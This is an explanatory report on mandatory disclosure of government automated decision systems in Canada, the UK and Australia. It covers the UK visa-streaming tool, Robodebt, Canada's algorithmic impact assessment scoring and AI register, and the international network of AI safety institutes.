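# Mandatory AI transparency in public services and national AI safety institutes in Canada, the UK and Australia

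## Why governments began to disclose their use of AI and to set up safety institutes

Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia each require many of their public bodies to publish information about the artificial intelligence (AI) they use, and each has a national institute that studies or tests the most advanced AI models. The disclosure rules mainly cover software that governments use on their citizens and visitors, for example to sort visa applications or calculate welfare debts. The institutes deal with models that a few companies build and sell worldwide. In early December 2026, an Australian law on disclosing automated decisions was due to take effect within days, and the UK was legislating on AI incidents.

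### Automated decision systems and frontier models

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps an official make, a decision about a person or organisation. Some of these systems are simple enough to work through by hand. In 2015 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, began to roll out a "streaming tool" that sorted visa applications by risk. Staff of the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), the ministry's official watchdog, saw it in use in 2017. ICIBI's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* describes it as a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about the applicant that ended in a rating of green, amber or red. An officer then granted or refused the visa. Home Office staff remembered that once, when one question was temporarily lost, some applications that would normally have been green were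 rated amber, which meant extra checks.

That is not true of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Developers train such a model on enormous amounts of data and discover much of what it can do only by testing it afterwards. The concern with the visa tool is whether it treated applicants fairly and lawfully, whereas with a frontier model, governments want to know what anyone might do with it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists disinformation, cyberattacks and help with chemical weapons, along with some experts' concern that people could lose control of advanced systems. If an agency builds a frontier model into a decision system, both sets of concerns apply.

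### The UK visa-streaming tool

Officially, the streaming tool determined only how closely an officer examined an application. The table shows ICIBI's figures for visit visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017, along with the number of decisions managers expected an officer to make each day.

| Rating | Applications | Visas issued | Expected decisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.36% | 75 |
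| Amber | 3,662 | 81.08% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.59% | 25 |

These figures don't prove that the colours influenced officers, since an accurate risk rating would produce the same pattern and officers approved nearly half of the red cases. Stronger evidence comes from the office's quality checks, which focused on decisions that contradicted the colour, such as refusing a green case or approving a red one. Managers had no routine duty to review the rest. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. ICIBI warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing rating, and of the risk that the sorting tool would in practice determine the decision.

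The role of nationality became public later. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit, and the Home Office admitted in a letter that nationality was one of the factors. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that the Home Office kept a list of suspect nationalities, and that anyone who held one of them automatically got a red rating. A nationality could be added to the list by accumulating "adverse events", which included overstaying and visa refusals. Red ratings led to more refusals, and those refusals helped to keep the nationality on the list. The challengers argued that this was irrational, and discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010.

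The Home Office denied discrimination but stopped using the tool on 7 August 2020, before any hearing. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* claims this was the first successful judicial review (a court challenge to the lawfulness of official action) of a UK government algorithmic decision system, which is generous because no judge ruled on the claim. According to Civil Service World, government lawyers wrote that the redesign did not mean the home secretary accepted the allegations.

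Inspectors returned in 2023, and ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations* found that the replacement appeared to comply with equality law, but the public still cannot check this. In *An inspection of overstayers*, Tuckett (2026) accepts that the current routing software makes the work more efficient, but notes that it affects how much scrutiny an application receives and that its risk profiles "remain secret". Tuckett asks for somewhat more openness, while accepting that the Home Office must not help people get around legitimate controls.

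### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and did great damage with simple arithmetic. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services therefore spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported at the time. If the two did not match, the person had to explain the difference. If they did not explain it satisfactorily, the department declared a debt.

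Averaging income across fortnights gives the right answer for someone on a steady wage, but for someone who works irregularly it adds income they did not earn to the lean fortnights, which are when people claim benefits. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge.

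The case of Deanna Amato, a former student, shows how the debts were calculated. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) records that she earned A$24,811 from a café in the year to June 2012. The department divided that by 366 days and multiplied by 14, which gave A$949.05 a fortnight. It used this figure instead of the earnings she had reported while on a student benefit, and concluded that she owed A$2,924.28, plus a penalty. An official worked through the steps and tried to telephone her, so a person was involved throughout. The letters went to an address she had left in 2014. In September 2018 the government took her whole tax refund, A$1,709.87, and she learned of the debt only the following January, from her accountant.

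She sued in June 2019. The department then obtained records from her employer and her bank for the first time. They showed that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$482.83 and A$3.81 in two others.

Amato's was one of hundreds of thousands of cases. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It promised to refund the money, and had returned A$707.9 million by the time of a first class-action settlement in 2021, which added A$112 million. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants had never seen. These supported a new allegation that officials had known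 the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of this as compensation. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The court also accepted that many documented deaths were connected with the debts.

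Both schemes went wrong without machine learning, which helps explain why several of the rules in these three countries cover simple software as well as AI.

### Three kinds of transparency

*Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site about the UK's disclosure standard, cites Robodebt as one reason for having such a standard. It also points to the algorithm that estimated British school grades during the 2020 pandemic, and to reports of discrimination by Danish welfare algorithms. It argues that secrecy made many of these controversies worse, and that earlier disclosure would have let outsiders find problems before the software went into use. The extent to which this is true depends on what a government discloses and to whom.

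A public record explains to anyone who wants to read it what a system is for, what data it uses, how it reaches a result and what the official does with that result. Its likely readers are journalists, researchers, lawyers and legislators. It is suited to helping them find faults in the method itself. A plain account of income averaging would have let any welfare lawyer spot the problem without knowing any claimants. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), Canada's AI register and the transparency statements of Australian agencies are all public records, though they differ considerably in detail.

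Notice is a message informing the person affected that software is playing a part in their case. If it reaches them, it prompts them to ask questions and seek a review in time. Amato did not receive the letters sent to her, and even if she had, she would have learned about a mismatch in her income but little about the averaging behind the debt.

An explanation gives the reasons for one decision, with the facts and figures that produced it. Amato eventually received something like this in March 2019, when the department sent her a schedule of the calculations behind her debt, which it had by then cut to A$2,504.42. The schedule accurately showed how the department had calculated the debt, but the method was wrong, and she had to go to court to take the matter further.

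The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departmental websites state where the government automates decisions and describe the process in plain language, and that departments open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended a clear way for people affected by a decision to seek review, and a body with power to audit the systems.

Australia's Robodebt scheme continued even though the government had received legal advice that income averaging was unlawful and a tribunal had rejected the practice in numerous individual cases. Wider publicity might well have shortened the scheme, and the royal commission recommended publishing significant first-level tribunal rulings on social security. But ignorance was only part of the trouble, because the people running the scheme already had the essential information and for years nobody compelled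 them to act on it.

### Administrative rules and statutory duties

Whether anyone can compel a public body to disclose depends largely on where the duty comes from. An administrative rule, such as a directive, standard or policy, binds public bodies by executive authority. Ministers or a central agency can issue, amend or withdraw it quickly, without a vote in parliament. If a department ignores the rule, the consequences usually stay inside government, such as a reminder or perhaps trouble getting the next project approved. A statutory duty comes from legislation. Changing it normally takes more legislation, and a regulator or court may be able to enforce it.

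Legal challenges based on statute ended both failures. The visa challengers relied on the Equality Act and also argued that the Home Office had failed to carry out an impact assessment required by data protection law. In the Robodebt litigation, the court declared that debts based solely on averaging were not valid decisions under the Social Security Act. No claimant had to show that a department had broken a transparency policy. A claimant who could show only that would usually have had a much weaker case, although courts sometimes hold a public body to a policy it has published.

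Most of the AI disclosure rules in the three countries are administrative. In Canada they come from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that sets management rules for federal departments. In the UK, the Government Digital Service, a central unit within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, maintains the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Australia's policy on AI in government comes from the Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees federal digital projects. An exception is Australia's new duty to disclose automated decisions, which is statutory.

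### The Bletchley and Seoul summits and the institutes' network

In 2023, governments had little to disclose about frontier models because they knew little about them. The UK government observed that year that most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, and that outsiders could not verify the results.

The UK convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) described as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group, which did not include China, backed collaboration on testing the next generation of models (UK government, 2023). The group was made up of ten countries, among them Australia, Canada and the UK,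 together with the EU and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The UK used the summit to launch the first AI safety institute, a state body that researches or tests advanced AI. The government said the institute would not regulate AI, certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. According to the UK government, the United States, Japan and Singapore had also created institutes by the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

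At Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which covers cooperation among these bodies. Its wording is cautious. It describes a "shared ambition" to build a network and lists steps that the signatories "may" take, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and designing tests together. It sets no deadline and imposes no obligations.

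The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States as founders. Kenya had not signed at Seoul, while Germany and Italy had signed but did not join individually. Australia had no institute yet, but it could join because the statement also admitted "government mandated offices" that work on AI safety.

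In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Whatever the politics behind it, the new name fairly describes the network's work, since its ten members compare methods for testing AI and try to agree on good practice.

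They met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, as they completed their first joint guidance. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AISI, summarises the guidance, which is for outside organisations that test models. It covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the question, and how to record settings and scoring rules so that two laboratories can compare their results. It also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, because a model looks less capable than it is when testers put in too little effort.

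Canada's institute added an essay on how much evaluators should publish. The essay argues that they should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold material that could help an attacker, such as test questions on chemical and biological weapons or working techniques for breaking a model's safeguards. The network's next guidance will focus on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

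## Canada's directive on automated decisions and its impact assessment

Canada regulates government algorithms mainly through the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an administrative rule that the Treasury Board launched in March 2019. Before a federal department puts an automated decision system into use, it must complete a scored questionnaire, the algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), and publish the results. The score places the system at one of four impact levels. At the lowest level, the department has to do little more than explain the system publicly, while at the highest it needs approval from cabinet ministers. The Treasury Board has amended the directive three times, in 2021, 2023 and 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

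### Which departments and systems the directive covers

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The biggest exception is the Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax authority, which is exempt under the statute that created it. The Canadian Armed Forces are also not covered because, unlike the Department of National Defence, they do not meet the legal definition of a department. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also exempts agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The directive does not bind provinces or cities.

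Within the 97 institutions, the directive applies to any system that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. An authorised official makes such a decision under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative, and it affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a work permit, approving a drug for sale and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The person affected can be a foreigner living abroad or, since 2023, a federal employee or a candidate for a federal job.

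The directive applies even if a system only gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of the client's file, whoever makes the final decision. It covers rules written by hand as well as neural networks. A Canadian version of the Home Office's visa-streaming tool, which was only a decision tree, would have needed an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA).

The directive applies only to software that replaces or assists human judgment. It excludes programs that just perform a calculation or apply a criterion straight from the law, such as a minimum age of 18. It also excludes spam filters and chatbots that point people to government web pages. Research is excluded until a department tries the system on real clients, even in a small pilot.

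The exemption for calculations is harder to apply than it looks. Robodebt's central step was division, and officials who believed the law allowed income averaging might have classed the whole scheme as a calculation. On a fair reading, the directive would have covered it, because the Government of Canada counts data matching and assessments of individual clients as covered activities, and no law required officials to average incomes. But each department classifies its own systems, normally with advice from its own lawyers.

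The directive also excludes some systems because of their age. It covers those that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, plus older ones that it has significantly modified since. Security patches and routine maintenance don't count as modifications, but new analytical functions or a new group of clients do. *Question Period Note* (2026), a ministerial briefing from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, explains that in 2018 IRCC began using statistical models to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated both models, added a third for the rest of the world and published an AIA. IRCC has no AIA for its electronic travel authorisation system, which gives final approval to some applications without an officer. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* says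 this is because IRCC developed the system before the requirement existed.

A separate Treasury Board policy exempts national security systems from the directive. The government still asks, but does not require, departments that use such systems for administrative decisions to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can, and suggests that some could publish an algorithmic impact assessment. It describes this approach as still evolving. For other systems, a department that cannot meet a requirement can ask the Enterprise Architecture Review Board, an internal body that reviews federal technology projects, for an exception.

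### How the AIA turns answers into a score

A department completes the AIA at the start of the design phase, when the results can still shape the project, and again just before launch, to check that the answers describe the system it built. It publishes the second version in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. It must then review the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

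The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department has taken to reduce that risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, clients, authority) | 10 | 22 |
| System (capabilities, who built it, who is accountable) | 9 | 17 |
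| Algorithm (explainability, learning during use) | 9 | 15 |
| Decision (type of decision) | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (rights, health, income, reversibility and so on) | 20 | 52 |
| Data (personal information, sources, security, bias) | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** |

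The points from the risk questions add up to the raw impact score, and those from the mitigation questions add up to the mitigation score. The tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score only if the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum. The raw impact score, less any deduction, is the current score. The system's level depends on the current score as a percentage of the maximum risk score, 169. Level I, at which automation is expected to have little or no impact, covers scores up to 25%. Level II (moderate) runs up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) covers everything above that.

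Suppose a department wants to automate part of a benefits decision, and its answers score 12 points for the project, 10 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 1 for the decision, 31 for impact and 33 for data. The raw impact score is 95, or 56% of 169, which is Level III. The department needs at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 62, to earn a 15% deduction. That would reduce the current score to 80.75, or 48%, and move the system to Level II, whereas with 61 points it would stay at Level III. One mitigation point therefore determines whether a human has to make the final decision, as Level III requires, or the system can decide alone, as Level II allows. The same is true for any raw score from 87 to 99.

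The point values also make the upper levels hard to reach. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question would get 52 points from them, or 31% of the total, and would need at least 35 more from other areas to rise above Level II. Level IV requires 129 points, more than the impact and data areas can supply together. A dangerous system would probably score in several areas at once, but the scoring gives much more weight to things like the number of data sources than to how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone.

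Another weakness is how the assessment scores unknown answers. If a department does not know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells it to "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but lenient for risk questions, because a department that has not looked into a risk gets the same score as one that has ruled it out.

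The department also does its own assessment. The Secretariat maintains the tool, oversees compliance and helps departments with the answers. A department should be ready to supply evidence if asked.

### What each level requires

The table below follows the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the 2025 amendments. The final version numbers some clauses differently and may also differ in wording.

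| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same as Level I | Notice must also direct people to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of the system on a public website | Also individual reasons when a decision denies a benefit or service, or is a regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
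| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; people can override it | Same as Level I | A human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Publication before launch | AIA | AIA and peer review, in full or summary | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |

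An assistant deputy minister is a senior official in charge of a programme, and a deputy head is the civil servant who runs the department. At every level, the department must consult its lawyers at the concept stage, test the data and the model for bias, monitor results once the system is running, and tell people how to challenge a decision. If it buys proprietary software, it must keep the right to access and test that software. From Level II up, it must also carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus (GBA Plus), a study of how the system could affect different groups, for example by sex, age, race or disability.

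The individual explanation is the most demanding item for a department, at least on paper. Under the draft, it should give the main factors behind the result, for example by describing the decision tree or the weights the system gave to different factors, and explain how officers used the output. To meet this standard, a Robodebt letter would have had to describe the income averaging.

Peer review is weaker than its name suggests. Levels II and III require only one reviewer, who can be an academic, a researcher from a non-governmental organisation, a contractor or a civil servant from any level of government. At Level IV, any government reviewers must come from a short list of technical bodies, such as Statistics Canada. The department picks the reviewer. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also lets the department decide whether the reviewer's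 background is adequate, and requires that the reviewer be able to get security clearance.

### A published AIA: sorting work permit applications

In September 2023 IRCC published an AIA for two tools that sort work permit applications from people already in Canada. One handles permits for recent graduates, and the other handles different kinds of extension. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) lists backlogs and processing times that had exceeded the department's service standards during the pandemic as reasons for the project.

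Each tool first checks whether an application is routine. If it is, the tool records that the applicant is eligible, meaning they meet the conditions for the permit. An officer then checks admissibility, which can depend on factors such as medical results and enforcement records, and makes the final decision. If the application is not routine, the tool places it in a tier according to its complexity, and an officer assesses the whole application. Neither tool can refuse an application or recommend refusal. IRCC staff wrote all the rules without using machine learning.

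The tools scored 52 for raw impact and 35 for mitigation on an older version of the questionnaire, which put them at Level II. The mitigation measures earned no deduction, so the current score was also 52. The AIA lists the points for each answer. Questions about data accounted for 22 of the 52 points, including four each for using personal information, combining several sources and connecting to other IT systems. IRCC also received four points for "very high" stakes and three for working in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. But it answered "little to no impact" to all five questions about effects on rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment, which added one point each.

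IRCC reconciles these answers by arguing that the tools can only help applicants. Since they approve eligibility and never deny it, any harm must come from an officer's decision. This argument is reasonable for automatic approvals, but the tools also sort the other applications. Officers receive a spreadsheet with the triage result for every application, including those the tool did not find routine. In the UK, inspectors worried that a similar label would encourage officers to look for reasons to refuse.

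IRCC knows about this risk. It trains officers not to let the triage result influence them, and its manual describes the tiers as administrative groupings that carry no information about risk. It also checks whether officers would have made the same positive eligibility findings as the tools, and claims that this ensures the tools have not introduced bias. The check can reveal whether a tool approves people it should not, but not whether officers refuse more people because a tool marked their cases as complex. IRCC would need to compare officers' decisions on similar applications with and without the label to find that out.

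The AIA explains what the tools do and which part of the decision they automate. It also says that the data includes border enforcement records and information from other countries, mainly the United States, Australia and New Zealand. It doesn't explain what makes an application routine, because IRCC keeps the rules and the spreadsheets secret to protect the immigration system from abuse. When asked for the criteria that the tools apply to client data, IRCC described its checks on data quality and its vetting of the rules. It gave no figure for the share of applications that the tools approve as eligible, either in the project description or in its answers about impact.

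The score does not reflect the fact that no applicant can read the rules. The questionnaire asked whether the algorithm would be a "(trade) secret" and whether it would be hard to interpret or explain. IRCC answered no to both, for zero points each. Both answers are defensible, since the rules belong to the government and are simple.

Critics have made the same complaint about IRCC's overseas visa models. In a submission to the House of Commons, Bellissimo Law Group objected that neither the public nor the officers who decide the applications could see the rules that pick out complex cases. Keeping the rules from officers may reduce the temptation to follow them blindly, but it also hides bad rules from the people best placed to notice them.

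The peer review for those visa models is not much help. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) comes with a review that the National Research Council, a federal research body, wrote in 2018, before the directive existed and about four years before IRCC extended the models worldwide. IRCC acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the directive requires.

The department has published more about a later tool, which sorts work permit applications under International Experience Canada, a programme for young foreigners. IRCC's *Peer review of the International Experience Canada work permit eligibility model* explains in its summary that the model uses criteria officers already applied, and that these were not generated by AI. IRCC also published the GBA Plus for this tool. In a 2026 briefing, the department presented both documents as extra transparency, although the directive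 had made publishing peer review findings compulsory in 2023, subject to a transition period.

### The 2023 and 2025 amendments

The 2023 amendments fixed problems that the Secretariat's staff had identified. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, found that the directive did not protect federal employees, even though departments had started to use AI in hiring. The directive also required a "meaningful explanation" without defining one. Departments had to get a peer review but did not have to publish anything about it, and the deadline for releasing an AIA was unclear.

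The 2021 version of the directive required departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) before launching a system and to release the results, but it did not tie the release to the launch (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021). In spring 2021, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) launched a system for sorting applications from the spouses and partners of people in Canada. According to *CIMM* (2023), IRCC's answer to a question from a member of Parliament, the department published the AIA on 5 August, so the system was in use for weeks or months before the public could read the assessment.

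The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) describes changes that took effect on 25 April 2023. Departments now had to publish both the algorithmic impact assessment and the peer review findings before launching a system. They also had to test models, as well as data, for bias. The directive was expanded to cover internal services such as hiring, performance management and security screening, and the government changed its reviews of the directive from every six months to every two years. New systems had until October 2023 to comply, and existing ones until April 2024.

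The next review produced the amendments of 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada says they increase transparency, make senior officials more accountable, and improve testing and monitoring. The more detailed draft of November 2024 proposed extending notice to Level I systems and requiring an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II, which had previously needed no approval under the directive. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. Before launch, they would also have to send the Secretariat a summary of how the system met the directive's requirements.

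The draft reduced transparency in one respect, by removing the 2023 text's requirement that departments release source code the government owned. That requirement had exempted code that handled highly sensitive data or that access-to-information law would protect. The current directive appears to omit the requirement too, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat now cites clause 6.2.6, which used to contain it, as the clause on access to proprietary systems.

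The questionnaire grew with the directive, from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* to 65 and 41 now. Comparing scores from different years is therefore risky. IRCC's 52 points would be 31% of today's maximum, still Level II, but IRCC answered different questions.

### The June 2026 deadline for older systems

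Departments got an extra year to comply for systems they had developed or bought before 24 June 2025. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, from a Canadian consultancy, gives the deadline as 24 June 2026. The change was substantial for some systems. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage the employment insurance workload show a raw impact score of 30, which put the model at Level I. The rules at the time did not require peer review, GBA Plus or notice to claimants at that level. If the final amendments match the draft, claimants should have been getting notice since June.

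More than five months after the deadline, there seems to be no public count of the systems that met it. The 2024 draft would have the Secretariat publish an annual summary of what departments report, which would be the obvious place for such a count.

The deadline also did not apply to systems from before April 2020, which remain outside the directive unless a department modifies them significantly. IRCC's electronic travel authorisation system can therefore keep approving travellers without an AIA, even though it automates more of the decision than the work permit tools do.

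### Published and missing assessments

Departments were slow to start publishing AIAs. Bitar and colleagues, whose review went out for consultation in 2022, counted five on the Open Government Portal. They pointed out that the directive covered only systems from after April 2020, and that the pandemic had taken up many departments' resources. They also thought many institutions might not have heard of the directive or might not have known which systems it covered.

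IRCC had published seven AIAs by September 2023, all at Level II, and has since added at least three more, including one for study permit extensions released in November 2025. The department describes itself as the most frequent publisher of AIAs in the federal government. The Open Government Portal also lists one for the inspection of employers who hire temporary foreign workers, released in June 2025, and one from 2021 for the proof-of-vaccination feature of ArriveCAN, the government's pandemic travel app. With the one for the employment insurance model, the total is at least 13. The true total is probably higher, but even a few dozen would be few for 97 institutions.

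A low number of algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) does not prove that departments are breaking the rule, because many may have few automated decision systems, or only old ones. The Immigration and Refugee Board, which hears asylum claims, told Parliament in 2023 that it had completed no AIAs and had bought no AI or automated decision services.

IRCC's own public list of tools provides stronger evidence of gaps. It marks an AIA as "not required" for four triage tools that assign applications to officers. These applications are for in-Canada visitor visas, study permits, permits for seasonal farm workers from Mexico and certain skilled-worker permits. IRCC says an AIA isn't required because the tools neither make nor recommend an administrative decision. But the directive also covers systems that support a decision at any point in the process, including those that use rules people wrote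 from experience and judgment. The official guidance exempts triage only where it follows rules set out in law that need no interpretation, such as age or province of residence.

If the four tools only divide work evenly among officers, IRCC is probably right. If they separate simple cases from difficult ones, as the work permit tools do, an AIA looks necessary, at least for any tool dating from after April 2020. IRCC describes them only as assigning applications "based on file properties", so an outsider can't tell which they do. The list also seems inconsistent with IRCC's claim in its 2026 briefing that it conducts AIAs for "all automated systems that support officer decision-making".

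The same list shows an AIA still "in progress" for a processing aid that gathers application information into a single spreadsheet for officers. IRCC argues that this tool makes no decisions and uses no rules, but the government's own examples of covered activities include presenting information from several sources to an officer.

Canada's AI register, a public list of federal AI systems, offers another way to look for missing AIAs, although a system can legitimately be listed without one.

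### What happens to a department that ignores the directive

The 2023 text allows the Treasury Board to respond to non-compliance with any measure it considers appropriate and the Financial Administration Act permits. The text refers readers to the Framework for the Management of Compliance, a general Treasury Board document on breaches of its policies, for details. As Bitar and colleagues explain, the mildest responses are training, education and collaboration. In serious cases, individuals can face financial penalties and institutions can lose some of their authority to act. The 2024 draft removed the section on consequences from the directive. This may not matter much, since the framework also applies to the Treasury Board's other mandatory policies.

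At the time of the 2022 review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive. In 2023 IRCC told Parliament that neither the department nor any employee had been found in breach. It also said it had received a perfect score on the directive in the latest Management Accountability Framework, the Secretariat's assessment of how well departments are run. The Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* names this framework as its means of assessing compliance with the transparency rules. The perfect score does not resolve the doubts about the four triage tools, because IRCC does not think the directive requires AIAs for them.

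The directive does not create a complaints body for people affected by automated decisions. An applicant whose work permit IRCC refuses can apply again or ask the Federal Court to review the refusal. But the directive gives the applicant no way to make IRCC publish a missing AIA or correct a misleading answer in an existing one. Enforcement is up to the Secretariat and, above it, the ministers on the Treasury Board.

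## Canada's public register of federal AI systems

Canada's algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) cover only software involved in administrative decisions, and until late 2025 the government had no list of the rest of its AI. In September 2025, Kara Beckles, a Treasury Board official responsible for privacy and data, admitted there was no "full and complete list", according to Global News' *Federal government planning public registry for its new AI projects*. On 28 November the Treasury Board published the AI register. It has 409 entries from 42 institutions, and anyone can download it from the Open Government Portal.

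### Who supplies entries, and on what authority

The register fulfils a government promise, and no binding rule requires it. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* made a public register a priority and stated that departments "should" identify their AI uses and prepare to report them. The government repeated the promise in its action plan for the Open Government Partnership, an international body that has independent reviewers assess its members' reforms. The partnership's *Publish a Government of Canada Artificial Intelligence (AI) Register* page lists the review of this commitment as still pending.

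No Treasury Board directive appears to require departments to supply entries or keep them accurate. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat could have asked for entries in its *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities*, issued in January 2026, but the guide only recommends that departments track their AI uses and never mentions the register.

The Government of Canada assembled the first version of the register from published AIAs, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions, an inventory of government services, and personal information banks (official descriptions of the personal data that institutions hold). Departments did not have to submit anything, but the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* records that they received the results to verify. This method produced a first list quickly, but it relied on earlier disclosures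 and could easily miss systems they did not cover.

The register covers 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. Some of the others may use no AI, but before the launch Beckles described "a handful of projects in every department", or at least in all the medium and large ones, so the register is probably incomplete.

The register deliberately excludes AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Beckles did not want an entry every time an analyst used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to help write an email. It is harder to decide which other uses of generative AI should be disclosed. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa suggests that an official who occasionally has a chatbot summarise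 some reading may not need to disclose it, but that a tribunal which routinely has AI summarise the evidence should.

The strategy also excludes systems that other policies forbid departments to disclose, which are to have "alternative oversight processes" instead. Scassa accepts secrecy for national security and defence against cyberattacks, but argues that the public has a clear interest in knowing about facial recognition and predictive policing. The Dutch national register has 13 entries related to policing, including facial recognition and predictive policing systems.

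Scassa explains that Ontario, by contrast, requires its ministries to report their AI uses every year to another ministry, but not to the public.

### What an entry contains

The register's data file has 23 columns, many of which give the same information in English and French. The table compares the register's fields with the contents of a published AIA.

| Subject | Register entry | Published AIA |
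|---|---|---|
| Identity | Number, name and institution | Project, department and responsible branch |
| Purpose | Short description, capabilities and expected results | Reasons for automating, and the decision involved |
| People involved | Primary users, developer and vendor | Clients, developer and accountable officials |
| Stage | Status and date, from development to retirement | Published before launch |
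| Data | Sources, use of personal information, personal information banks | Scored answers on sources, security and bias |
| Risk to people | No field | Scored answers and an impact level |
| Safeguards | Whether users get notice of the system | Scored answers on consultation, fairness and privacy |

The Canada Border Services Agency's entry for Fuzzy Search/SSAName3 shows how much a reader can learn from these fields. A fuzzy search finds records that nearly match, such as two spellings of the same name. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), a study of the whole register, describes the system as a tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. It also cites the system as an example of one that uses personal data and that an outside vendor develops or maintains.

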